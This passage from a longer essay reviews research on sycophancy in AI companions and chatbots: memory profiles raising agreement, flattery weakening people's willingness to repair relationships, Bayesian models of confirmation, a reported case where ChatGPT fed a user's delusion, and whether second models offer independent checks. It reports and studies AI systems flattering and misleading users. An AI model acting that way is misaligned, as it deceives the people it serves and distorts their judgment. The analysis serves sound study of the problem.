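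People's preference for agreement seems weaker than people who give this account usually assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three datasets of human choices between AI replies. In the dataset with the strongest preference, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. In the dataset with the weakest, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Part of the preference was for agreeing with correct claims, which isn't sycophancy.

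On Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare models, voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points when a user made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' AI grader considered wrong. In a dataset from five countries, people slightly favoured the less agreeable reply to such claims. So training a model on people's approval can teach it to flatter, but how much depends on whose approval the developer collects.

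Developers also use AI systems to score replies, and must tell them which qualities to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring guides for 20 attractive qualities without mentioning agreement. The guide for supportiveness still rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small model on each guide and again on a guide that rewarded the opposite quality. On average, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time after training on the original guides and 36.9% after training on the opposite ones. The gap was largest, at 6 points, for supportiveness, which is a common thing to want in a companion. The team had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen ones had mixed effects.

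The user's wording can also affect the answer. "You understand me better now, don't you?" invites a yes, much as Borges's question about Liv's feelings invited an answer about feelings. Users can also signal that they don't want an argument, so those who most need correction may be the least likely to get it. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found wrongful agreement with 34% of test messages that showed little openness to disagreement, and with 14% of those that showed a lot.

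The AI partner's memory of past conversations is another problem. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a study chatbot an average of 90 queries about whatever they would normally ask an AI. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each account ended with a question like "Was I wrong?" The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong.

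Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that the researchers had a model extract from those conversations.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
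| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than what the model knows about the user. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations that contained nothing about the student, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory did not make GPT 5.1 more agreeable.

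Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test with invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message raised wrongful agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The average increase was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Unlike Jain and colleagues, they found that long, unrelated text about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. Neither team tested a commercial product's memory feature or studied a companion relationship. Eight months of stored notes therefore probably make a companion more agreeable, but this has not been established.

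Jain and colleagues also had the students rate how closely two models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no difference on average, but the match was closer when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. A user who feels understood because her companion's answers match her views may therefore be partly right, since the model may have inferred those views, but the match doesn't make them any more likely to be true.

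Asking the companion to explain itself doesn't solve these problems. If the user asks why it mentioned her sister, the model generates an explanation from the text it has been given, as it does with any other reply. Unless the product includes its software logs in that text, the model has no list of the memories that the software retrieved or deleted. Lita's notes described a companion that kept noticing changes in itself, although the code meant to accumulate those changes never worked. A self-description can be accurate, for instance when the stored note about the sister is in the text. But the model could write an equally fluent explanation without the note, and the user sees only the explanation.

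### What flattery does to people's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives users reason to doubt that they would notice empty praise. The paper appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026.

They first tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts consisting of general requests for advice, accounts of conflicts, and statements describing deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful acts. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The accounts of conflicts included 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used, all by people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of these cases.

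The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict in which the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of those actions. The table compares people who got approval with people who got criticism.

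| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

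People also rated the flattering system's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody chose between the two directly. Participants often called the flattering system "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only repeated their view. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't significantly reduce its effect on their judgment.

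These results don't show how much of the difference flattery caused. The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval, so some or all of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than approval raising it. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people who felt they were in the right may have been correct. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions shortly after one exchange, and nobody knows whether the effect would grow or fade over eight months. The experiments do show that people's views of their own conduct follow the system's verdict, and that people don't rate a system lower for flattering them.

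### Evidence chosen to fit the belief

The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Such omissions can mislead a user even if every sentence the companion produces is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the evidence has been selected.

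In their model, a person starts with some evidence and gives each possible hypothesis, *h*, a probability. She picks one hypothesis, *h\**, and mentions it to a chatbot, which replies with a new piece of data, *d*. An unbiased chatbot ignores her hypothesis and draws the data from the way the world really is. A sycophantic chatbot draws it from p(*d* | *h\**), the distribution of data that one would expect if her hypothesis were true. She then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis and rescales the results to add up to 1:

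p(*h* | *d*) ∝ p(*d* | *h*) × p(*h*)

A user who talks to the unbiased chatbot gradually becomes confident in the hypothesis that best matches the truth. Batista and Griffiths prove that with the sycophantic chatbot, the average probability that users assign to each hypothesis doesn't change, across many users who start with the same evidence. The sycophantic chatbot only gives them data based on what they already believed, so they learn nothing new about the world from it.

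Suppose users think it equally likely that their companion has or hasn't learned to read their moods. If it has, 80% of its remarks about their moods should be right, and if it hasn't, 40% should be. A correct remark therefore doubles the odds that it has learned, and an incorrect one (20% against 60%) divides them by three. Each user asks for an example, and the companion chooses one to fit whichever hypothesis she mentions, so the example is correct 80% of the time if she mentions the first and 40% if she mentions the second. If half the users mention each hypothesis, 60% of them get a correct remark, which raises their probability from 50% to 67%. The other 40% get an incorrect one, which lowers it to 25%. The average is still 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25% = 50%.

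A single user who keeps mentioning the same hypothesis has a very different experience. If she believes that her companion has learned to read her moods and asks for ten examples, she will typically get eight correct remarks and two incorrect ones. Her odds for the belief rise to 2⁸ / 3², or about 28 to 1, which makes her 97% confident. Her only mistake is to treat the examples as a fair sample, since she would have received the same ones if the companion had learned nothing.

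Batista and Griffiths tested the model's predictions with 557 people and a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people assume something too specific, such as numbers that rise by two. Participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in each of three rounds, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence between rounds. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences.

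| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Without instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

When the researchers let the chatbot choose its own examples, it had much the same effect as when they told it to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of them lost confidence in their guesses. In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule. So an unhelpful choice of examples can mislead people even when the chatbot isn't enthusiastic or flattering.

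Some of the comparisons are weaker. The difference in discovery between sequences that fitted people's guesses and sequences that contradicted them could easily be due to chance. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed). A five-minute number puzzle is also very different from a relationship. Still, the user does something similar when she asks her companion for times it understood her. A list of ten real occasions would leave out the times it didn't, and she would need both to judge how well it understands her.

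Knowing about the problem helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated perfectly rational users who talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds about a claim that was either true or false. In each round, the user gave an opinion, and the chatbot replied with either a random fact or whatever would best support that opinion, inventing it if necessary. When the chatbot always supported the user's opinion, half of the users became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

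The researchers then tried stopping the chatbot from inventing facts and making users aware that it might be flattering them. Each remedy lowered the risk, but even both together did not remove it. Users who knew about the possible flattery were good at detecting a chatbot that flattered them most of the time. They did worse when it flattered them half the time or less, because they still had reason to believe some of what it told them. They also found flattery harder to detect when all the facts the chatbot gave them were true.

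These simulated users had no source of information except the chatbot. A real user can check her messages or ask her brother, so she may be less vulnerable than a perfect reasoner who can do neither. But she loses that advantage if she asks only the companion for an opinion.

### The arithmetic of a flattering validator

The first section's calculation for witnesses also works for the companion's agreement. The claim is again that the companion treats this user in a way it would treat nobody else, and the outsider again starts by giving it a 10% chance of being true. A very agreeable companion might have a 95% chance of agreeing with the claim if it is true and a 90% chance if it is false. These numbers are invented for illustration.

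| Companion's answers | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| One agreement | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.056 | 10.5% |
| Ten independent agreements | 1.056¹⁰ = 1.72 | 16% |
| One refusal to agree | 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5 | 5% |

The companion's agreement is almost no evidence that a claim is true, because it would agree with nine out of ten false claims. It rarely refuses to agree, but a refusal is twice as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so it halves the odds that the claim is true. It would take 13 independent agreements to cancel out one refusal. A refusal is still weaker evidence than a no from the independent witness in the first section, which would divide the odds by four.

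Ten agreements from an AI companion count as separate pieces of evidence only if the companion has a new chance to disagree each time. Usually it doesn't, because the same model generates every answer from the same memory. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who tries to check his memory of a train's departure time by picturing the timetable. If the picture comes from the same faulty memory, it can't correct the mistake. Wittgenstein compares this to buying several copies of the morning newspaper to make sure that what it says is true.

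A companion can be much like the extra newspapers. Suppose the user writes in February that the companion is the only one who really understands her, and the software stores this as a note. In September she asks whether it understands her, and the model draws on the note to answer yes, so the answer only repeats her own opinion. Asking again has some use, just as a second newspaper would reveal a misprint in the first. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating the question can expose a fluke reply, but it can't expose an error that comes from the note. The companion is also worse than the newspaper in one respect, because its answer can depend on who is asking, while the newspaper prints the same story for every buyer.

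Asking again can even destroy the value of a refusal. If the user asks up to three times, stops as soon as the companion agrees, and the answers are independent, she will get a yes 99.99% of the time when the claim is true and 99.9% when it is false. If she shows her brother only that yes, he learns almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

The user might argue with the companion instead of repeating the question. If the companion then changes its answer, it may be giving in or it may have found a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that correction is the larger effect when models have enough room to reason, and that correction and giving in are hard to separate when they don't. A changed answer is therefore better evidence if the user gave a new reason than if she only sounded hurt.

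The calculation also depends heavily on the 0.90 rate at which the companion is assumed to agree with false claims. If that rate were only 35%, a yes would raise the probability to 23%. Without profiles or other context, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested wrongly agreed with between 0.18% and 47.88% of test messages, so 90% would be high for a general assistant. But those messages weren't about the model's own relationship with a user, and no study covered here measures how often models agree with false claims about that. A user could roughly estimate the rate by making ten claims about the relationship that she knows are false and counting how many her companion accepts.

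Some denials are not evidence either. If a developer has trained a model to deny having feelings, it will deny them whether or not it has any. Other answers are much better evidence than a yes. If the user asks when her sister's operation was, without giving the date, a companion with no record of the date is unlikely to answer correctly. A correct answer is therefore good evidence that the software stored the date, though not that the companion understands what the operation meant to her.

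### "I told it to be critical"

Many users know that chatbots flatter people, and some tell theirs to be critical, which can make a real difference. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test, tried instructing models to hold their position under pressure while staying warm. This cut the rate of sycophancy from 27.4% to 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction was tuned to the test's own scoring rules, so a user who just asks for honesty should probably expect a smaller reduction. A colder instruction reduced sycophancy further, but the models then failed more often to give users appropriate validation, which a companion user may not be willing to give up.

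Asking the companion to criticise a claim can also make its criticism less informative. Suppose it now finds fault with 95% of false claims and 90% of true ones. Its criticism then lowers the probability that the claim is true only from 10% to 9.5%. Dissent was more informative earlier because it went against the companion's usual tendency to agree. Finding no fault would now be more informative than criticism, and would raise the probability to 18%.

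The criticism may also be easy to answer. In *The Productive Loop*, the cognitive psychologist Martell argues that chatbots asked for criticism tend to raise objections that the user can defeat, which leaves the user more confident than before. Martell doesn't provide data for this, but it would be a natural result of training on approval, since people may well enjoy winning an argument. It would also be hard to detect from the conversation alone, because the user can't see the objections that the model didn't raise.

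Martell's essay is about what he calls Synthcognition, in which a person and an AI system work so closely that they function as a single thinker. It opens with a sentence that an AI system generated for him: "I am not a reliable validator of my own most significant intellectual work." The "I" seems to refer to Martell, who had developed his ideas through years of work with AI. He thinks the sentence is almost certainly true, but adds that finding it convincing is no evidence that it is right, and that it may be the most sophisticated form of agreement the system has produced.

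Martell is right to be suspicious. When someone tells a chatbot that he worries about AI flattery, it is likely to produce an eloquent statement of the same worry, which itself flatters a careful user. The statement may still be true, since people are often poor judges of work they care about. But Martell had that reason to believe it before the chatbot produced it, and the chatbot's agreement adds little. Similarly, when a companion tells its user that it might only be telling her what she wants to hear, she has no more reason to trust its next compliment.

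He overstates the case when he writes that both remedies in the simulations fail, because Chandra and colleagues found that both reduced the risk. His advice to treat consistent agreement as a warning sign also goes too far. Such agreement is a reason to doubt the validator, but it isn't evidence against the claim. In the calculation above, even a very agreeable companion's yes slightly raised the probability that the claim was true.

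Martell concludes that the only reliable corrective is criticism from qualified people who have nothing to gain by agreeing, which he thinks rules out an AI system asked to play devil's advocate. That is too strict if the system acts as an AI critic, which looks for faults in a claim and leaves people to check them. For example, the companion might object that it was already asking about the user's sister in its first week, before it could have learned much about her. It may have raised this objection only because the user asked for one, but she can check the log to see whether it's true. If it is, it counts against her belief, whatever the companion's reason for raising it. If the objection is false, she has ruled out only that one and still doesn't know whether there is a better one.

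## Does a second AI system supply an outside view?

The user who doubts what her companion says can open a fresh session with the same model, try a model from a different company, or ask several models and see whether they agree. Each option gives her a more independent view than asking the companion again, but none provides all four kinds of independence.

| Second opinion | Stake | Involvement | Information | Error |
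|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | No | Yes | No | Very little |
| A model from another company | Mostly | Yes | No | Some |
| Models from several companies | Mostly | Yes | No | Some, but little more than one other model adds |

The company that runs the companion also runs the fresh session, and it earns money if she stays. A rival company gains nothing from her belief in this particular companion, but it has probably also trained its model on people's approval, so that model may still favor answers that please the user. None of these sessions has taken part in the relationship if the companion is the model together with its notes and instructions, but if the companion is the model itself, the fresh session is the same party without its notes. All the information these sessions have about the relationship comes from her. They may also share the companion's errors, but researchers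 have studied this mainly on tasks with known answers.

### The same model in a fresh session

A fresh session leaves out the stored notes and months of chat, so the model can't repeat a note the software saved in February unless the user pastes it in. But its training is the same, so if it tends to treat warm, specific replies as a sign of understanding, it will do so in every session. The replies it is judging here would also be much like its own, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites research in which LLMs favoured text they had written themselves.

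Song tested how much a fresh session helps when there is an answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five deliberate errors, such as a wrong fact or a contradiction, for a total of 150. Song had AI systems review every piece in ten different ways, three times each, which made 900 review sessions.

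Song scored the reviews with a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that were planted errors. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. The formula is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a piece contains five errors and a reviewer reports ten problems, three of which are real errors, the reviewer has a precision of 30%, a recall of 60% and an F1 of 40%. Flagging every line would not produce a high F1 because precision would be very low, and neither would reporting a single near-certain error, because recall would be low.

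The table shows six of the ten ways of reviewing, in which the reviewer's instructions contained the work but not the original request for it. Song averaged each score over many sessions, so the last column doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, in the conversation where it wrote the piece | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Claude, second look in that conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
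| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

The fresh session scored only 1.5 points higher than ordinary self-review, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the errors but made fewer unfounded complaints. Chance affected the results more than the change of session did, since three rounds of fresh-session reviews of the same 30 pieces found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

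Only the second look scored significantly worse than the fresh session. For that look, the model was instructed to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so a lower score is to be expected if it had already reported the easiest errors. The result may therefore not be a reason to avoid asking a companion to check itself again.

There is also no sign that leaving the original conversation changed which errors Claude noticed. Of the errors that at least one of two fresh sessions found, both found 52% on average, compared with 60% for a fresh session paired with a self-review.

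These were reviews of code and documents, where nobody was attached to the work and the conversation was an ordinary request. A companion's conversation history is longer and more personal, so removing it might matter more, especially for models that became more agreeable when given a user profile. A fresh session would therefore probably help more against flattery than it did against the errors in Song's experiment. It would not prevent errors that have other causes.

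### A different model

Models from other companies noticed partly different errors than Claude did. Of the errors that a fresh Claude session or a GPT-5.4 session found, both found 46% on average. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 37%. These figures are only suggestive, because overlap can also be low when one reviewer finds many more errors than the other.

Song also asked what someone with time for two reviews should do. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64 of the 150 errors, or 42.7%. One fresh Claude session and one GPT-5.4 session found 85, or 56.7%, a statistically significant difference.

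However, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors in the same round, as many as the two Claude sessions put together. The mixed pair may therefore have done better because it included a stronger reviewer, rather than because its two models were different. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 sessions on the 29 pieces where no session had failed. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 sessions found 76, a gap small enough to be due to chance. So the experiment supports asking a strong second model, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the difference between the models.

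Claude and GPT-5.4 also weren't statistically independent. They found 56 and 64 errors, respectively. If they had been independent, both would have found about 24 of the same errors, and both would have missed about 54. In fact, they found 35 of the same errors and both missed 65. Some errors are presumably easier for any reviewer to see. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer turned up only two more errors.

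An outside model also makes its own errors. Of the 1,995 complaints by outside models that matched no planted error, Song attributed 187 to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer denied the existence of a tool or feature it apparently hadn't learned about. Likewise, if the companion app added its memory feature after a second model's training ended, that model might tell the user that her companion can't possibly remember last month's conversations. She would be wrong to trust that correction just because it came from outside and was unwelcome.

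The study has serious limitations, many of which Song points out. It is a single-author preprint about software and documents. Claude wrote the pieces and planted the errors, according to Song's logs. A program matched complaints to planted errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A reviewer that found a real but unplanned flaw was given a lower precision score. Song couldn't check the Claude reviews against raw output and discarded one round of self-reviews because its origin was uncertain. The 56.7% was also the highest result for mixed pairs in three rounds, across which they found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of Claude sessions found between 30.0% and 42.7%. When Song reanalysed public data from another benchmark, mixing models gained half a point, too little to distinguish from no gain.

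### When models make the same mistakes

If two models tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

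| Collection | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Choosing another company's model helped surprisingly little. Pairs of models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than pairs from different companies in the first collection, and about 7 points more often in the second. The researchers adjusted both figures for accuracy, and the second also for features such as size and design. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

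More accurate models were also more alike in their errors. As models improve, they are wrong less often, but when one is wrong, another good model is more likely to make the same mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, the marking model counted shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models that were less accurate than itself. A user who asks a second model to check what her companion told her likewise risks having a shared mistake confirmed.

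Answering multiple-choice exams is very different from judging whether a reply shows understanding. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) comes closer to that task, because much of its data consists of people's ratings of things like student essays and chatbot replies. It compares LLMs with decision models, AI systems that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. One might expect such different systems to make different mistakes.

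In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, other AI systems mostly did not supply an outside view. The researchers collected 84 verdicts on which a decision model called Jev was most confident and disagreed with the human rating, then looked at how three LLMs from different companies judged the same items. The LLMs repeated Jev's answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. On all seven sets of graded ratings, the AI judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people.

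Some of those judgments may not have been errors. Where several people had rated an item, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed on, and a model that sides with the minority isn't obviously wrong. But the figures show that several AI systems can agree about an item's quality when the people who rated it, on average, judged otherwise. The AI-written personality descriptions in RealCompanion followed the same pattern.

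Rao and Callison-Burch also combined the judges' verdicts by vote, but no such jury was significantly more accurate than the best single judge. If a user asks five models whether her companion understands her and all five say yes, she has much less evidence than five independent opinions would give her.

The most dramatic figure in this literature, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models, is less informative than it seems. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to give probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website, all with answers that were already known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A correlation of 0 would mean the errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean a perfect relationship. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single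 oracle with some noise.

But errors measured this way are correlated even if the forecasts aren't. When the answer is yes, every forecaster who gave less than 100% was too low, and when it is no, every forecaster who gave more than 0% was too high. Suppose half the answers are yes, and two forecasters independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

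Spiro also found that the models' biases across five topics resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. Five topics are too few to establish much, but models may well have absorbed some human biases from human writing. The second model's errors may therefore not be independent of the user's, since both may have learned what being understood sounds like from the same novels and advice columns.

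### Why some errors don't carry over

Other research makes a second model look more useful. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied "self-consistent errors", in which a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in its standard reply and in 15 further samples. A user can't expose these errors by asking again. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but no fewer self-consistent ones. A standard detection method that treats varying answers as a warning sign did no better than chance on self-consistent errors.

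These self-consistent errors seldom appeared in another model. When Qwen2.5-14B made one, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues used this to build a better error detector, which combined signals from inside both the first model and a second one. In one test, the chance that the detector would rate a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one rose from 79% to 87%.

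The 9.6% is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found because the two studies counted different sets of questions. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues counted every question that the first model consistently got wrong, including those the second got right. Suppose a first model is consistently wrong on 100 questions. A second model gets 70 of them right and 30 wrong, and on 18 of those 30 it gives the same wrong answer as the first. On 10 of those 18, it gives that answer every time. The models agree on 60% of the questions that both get wrong, but only 10% of the first model's consistent errors recur consistently in the second.

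The question formats differ too. A model that answers a multiple-choice question wrongly has few options to choose from, whereas the open-ended questions in Tan and colleagues' study allowed many possible wrong answers. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models.

Which figure matters more to the user depends on how good the second model is at her kind of question. In the example, the second model would also get 30 of the first model's 100 errors wrong, and would give the same wrong answer on 18 of them, so its agreement would be fairly good evidence. If it got 90 wrong and agreed just as often when wrong, it would repeat 54. A second model is therefore most useful on questions it would usually answer correctly by itself, such as whether a piece of mathematics works. Nobody has measured how accurately models judge whether a companion understands someone, and it's not clear what would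 count as a correct answer.

### The case of Allan Brooks

A second chatbot can apparently help in practice. Fortune (2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness. Over 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. After about three weeks he broke free of the belief, reportedly with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Fortune attributes this last detail to the New York Times.

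Gemini had two advantages in this case. It hadn't spent weeks encouraging Brooks, and his claims were about mathematics and computer systems, which a model can assess without knowing him. A companion user's claim is harder for a second model to assess, because the evidence is the relationship itself.

One success also doesn't show how often this works. If a second chatbot agrees with someone's delusion, he has no reason to stop believing it, and a journalist may never hear of him. The outcome also depends on which chatbot he asks. In a study from April 2026 reported by 404 Media, researchers in New York and London simulated a user with signs of delusion and tested five models. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast did worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. So a later version of the chatbot that reportedly helped Brooks was among the less safe models in this test. An article from McGill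 University describes a similar test of eight models in sixteen scenarios, half of which only hinted at the delusion. Some models protected the simulated user better than others in that test too.

Both tests followed a model through a conversation with a deluded user. Someone who asks a second model for a single verdict may get a better answer, because that model has had less time to adapt to him. But if he keeps arguing with it, the second model is soon in much the same position as the first.

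### How to ask

The best-known advice on asking a second model comes from *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), a post by eggsyntax on the discussion forum LessWrong. It is for people who believe they have made a scientific discovery with a chatbot's help. Eggsyntax advises them to choose a leading model with which they haven't discussed the idea, and to use a new account if possible, or else make sure memory and personalisation are off. They should then attach a document with the key information and evidence, and ask for a careful critical analysis.

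The suggested request leaves out that the work is the user's own, because models often validate work that users present as their own. It also asks the model to assign probabilities to several hypotheses. A companion user could similarly describe the relationship as a stranger's and ask what else might explain the stranger's evidence.

The post also says to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it. A specific objection that the reader can check should count for as much as its reasons are worth, however the reader felt beforehand. But the request also asks for an overall verdict, and it is easy to find a welcome verdict impressive and an unwelcome one superficial. A user who would have told her friends about a yes has to take a no equally seriously.

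The post warns against taking a critical answer back to the first model, which may talk the user out of believing it. This is good advice for companion users, who might well be tempted to show the companion what another AI system wrote about it. The user should also keep her conversation with the second model short, because the second model may start to mislead her in the same way once it has picked up what she wants.

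The suggested request is also biased, because it mentions that some people have been fooled into believing they were doing novel research. This could easily lead a model to answer sceptically, so a sceptical answer is less informative than it would be after a neutral question. To find out how much less, the user can give the second model a comparison case, such as the same request with a log in which a generic chatbot comforts a stranger. If the answers are equally sceptical about both logs, she learns little about whether her own companion understands her. If they describe deep understanding in both, she should ignore the praise as well.

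The post says it is even more important that the user then work out a prediction that could fail, write it down in advance and test it. A second model's opinion is only a quick way to find out whether the idea deserves that effort, and its approval is not a test of the idea.

### What the user leaves out

A second model can assess only the material it is given, no matter how independent its judgment is. If that material is only the user's account, the model is an embedded observer.

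The user in the earlier example put her companion's accuracy at 73% instead of 50% because her memory was selective. If she describes the occasions she remembers to a second model, the best possible answer from her evidence is also 73%. Ten flawless models from ten companies would give the same answer, and their agreement would show only that they had calculated correctly from the same selective evidence.

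A user who summarises eight months of conversations with an AI companion has to leave out nearly everything, even if she isn't trying to hide anything, and she will naturally include what made her believe in the companion. Her summary may also contain her conclusions. If she writes that the companion "noticed" she was sad, the second model treats that as fact and has no way to tell that she had mentioned crying two messages earlier.

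Pasting in the complete log solves part of this problem, and a model can read a long log more thoroughly than most friends would. But the log doesn't show the developer's hidden instructions, any observations the software discarded, as Lita's did, or whether the user has stopped coming to dinner. Pasting it in also gives a second company everything she told the first, including anything she said about her sister.

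A second model can also get the relationship wrong by being too dismissive. Its training text contains many confident claims that chatbots understand nothing and that their users are lonely, and its developer may have trained it to discourage people from relying on AI companions. If its output describes the user's companion as only predicting words, it may be repeating a common opinion rather than reporting something found in her log. Her brother, who believes the same thing, would be wrong to count this as independent support.

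### A critic whose objections people check

A second model is most useful when the user doesn't have to rely on its opinion. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* (2025), another LessWrong post, is addressed to people whose chatbot has told them that their special relationship awakened it. Its author planned to show the essay to several LLMs, expecting them to praise it and then invent some criticisms because he seemed to want some. He still hoped they would catch a few real typos and careless inferences. He didn't need to trust the models for this, because he could check each typo himself.

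The same post argues that a critic that attacks everything is no better than one that praises everything. That is true if the user wants a verdict, but it is too pessimistic about criticism that people can check. If a model that always complains raises ten objections and two are right, the user can check them and learn two things she would not have learned from constant praise.

In practice, an AI validator differs from an AI critic in what the user asks for and what she does with the answer. Suppose she claims that the companion brings up her sister's illness at the right moments. If she asks a second model whether this is true and shows her brother that it said yes, she is using it as a validator. To use it as a critic, she gives it the full log and asks for a dated list of every time the companion mentioned the illness at a bad moment or failed to mention it when it mattered, and someone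 then looks up those messages.

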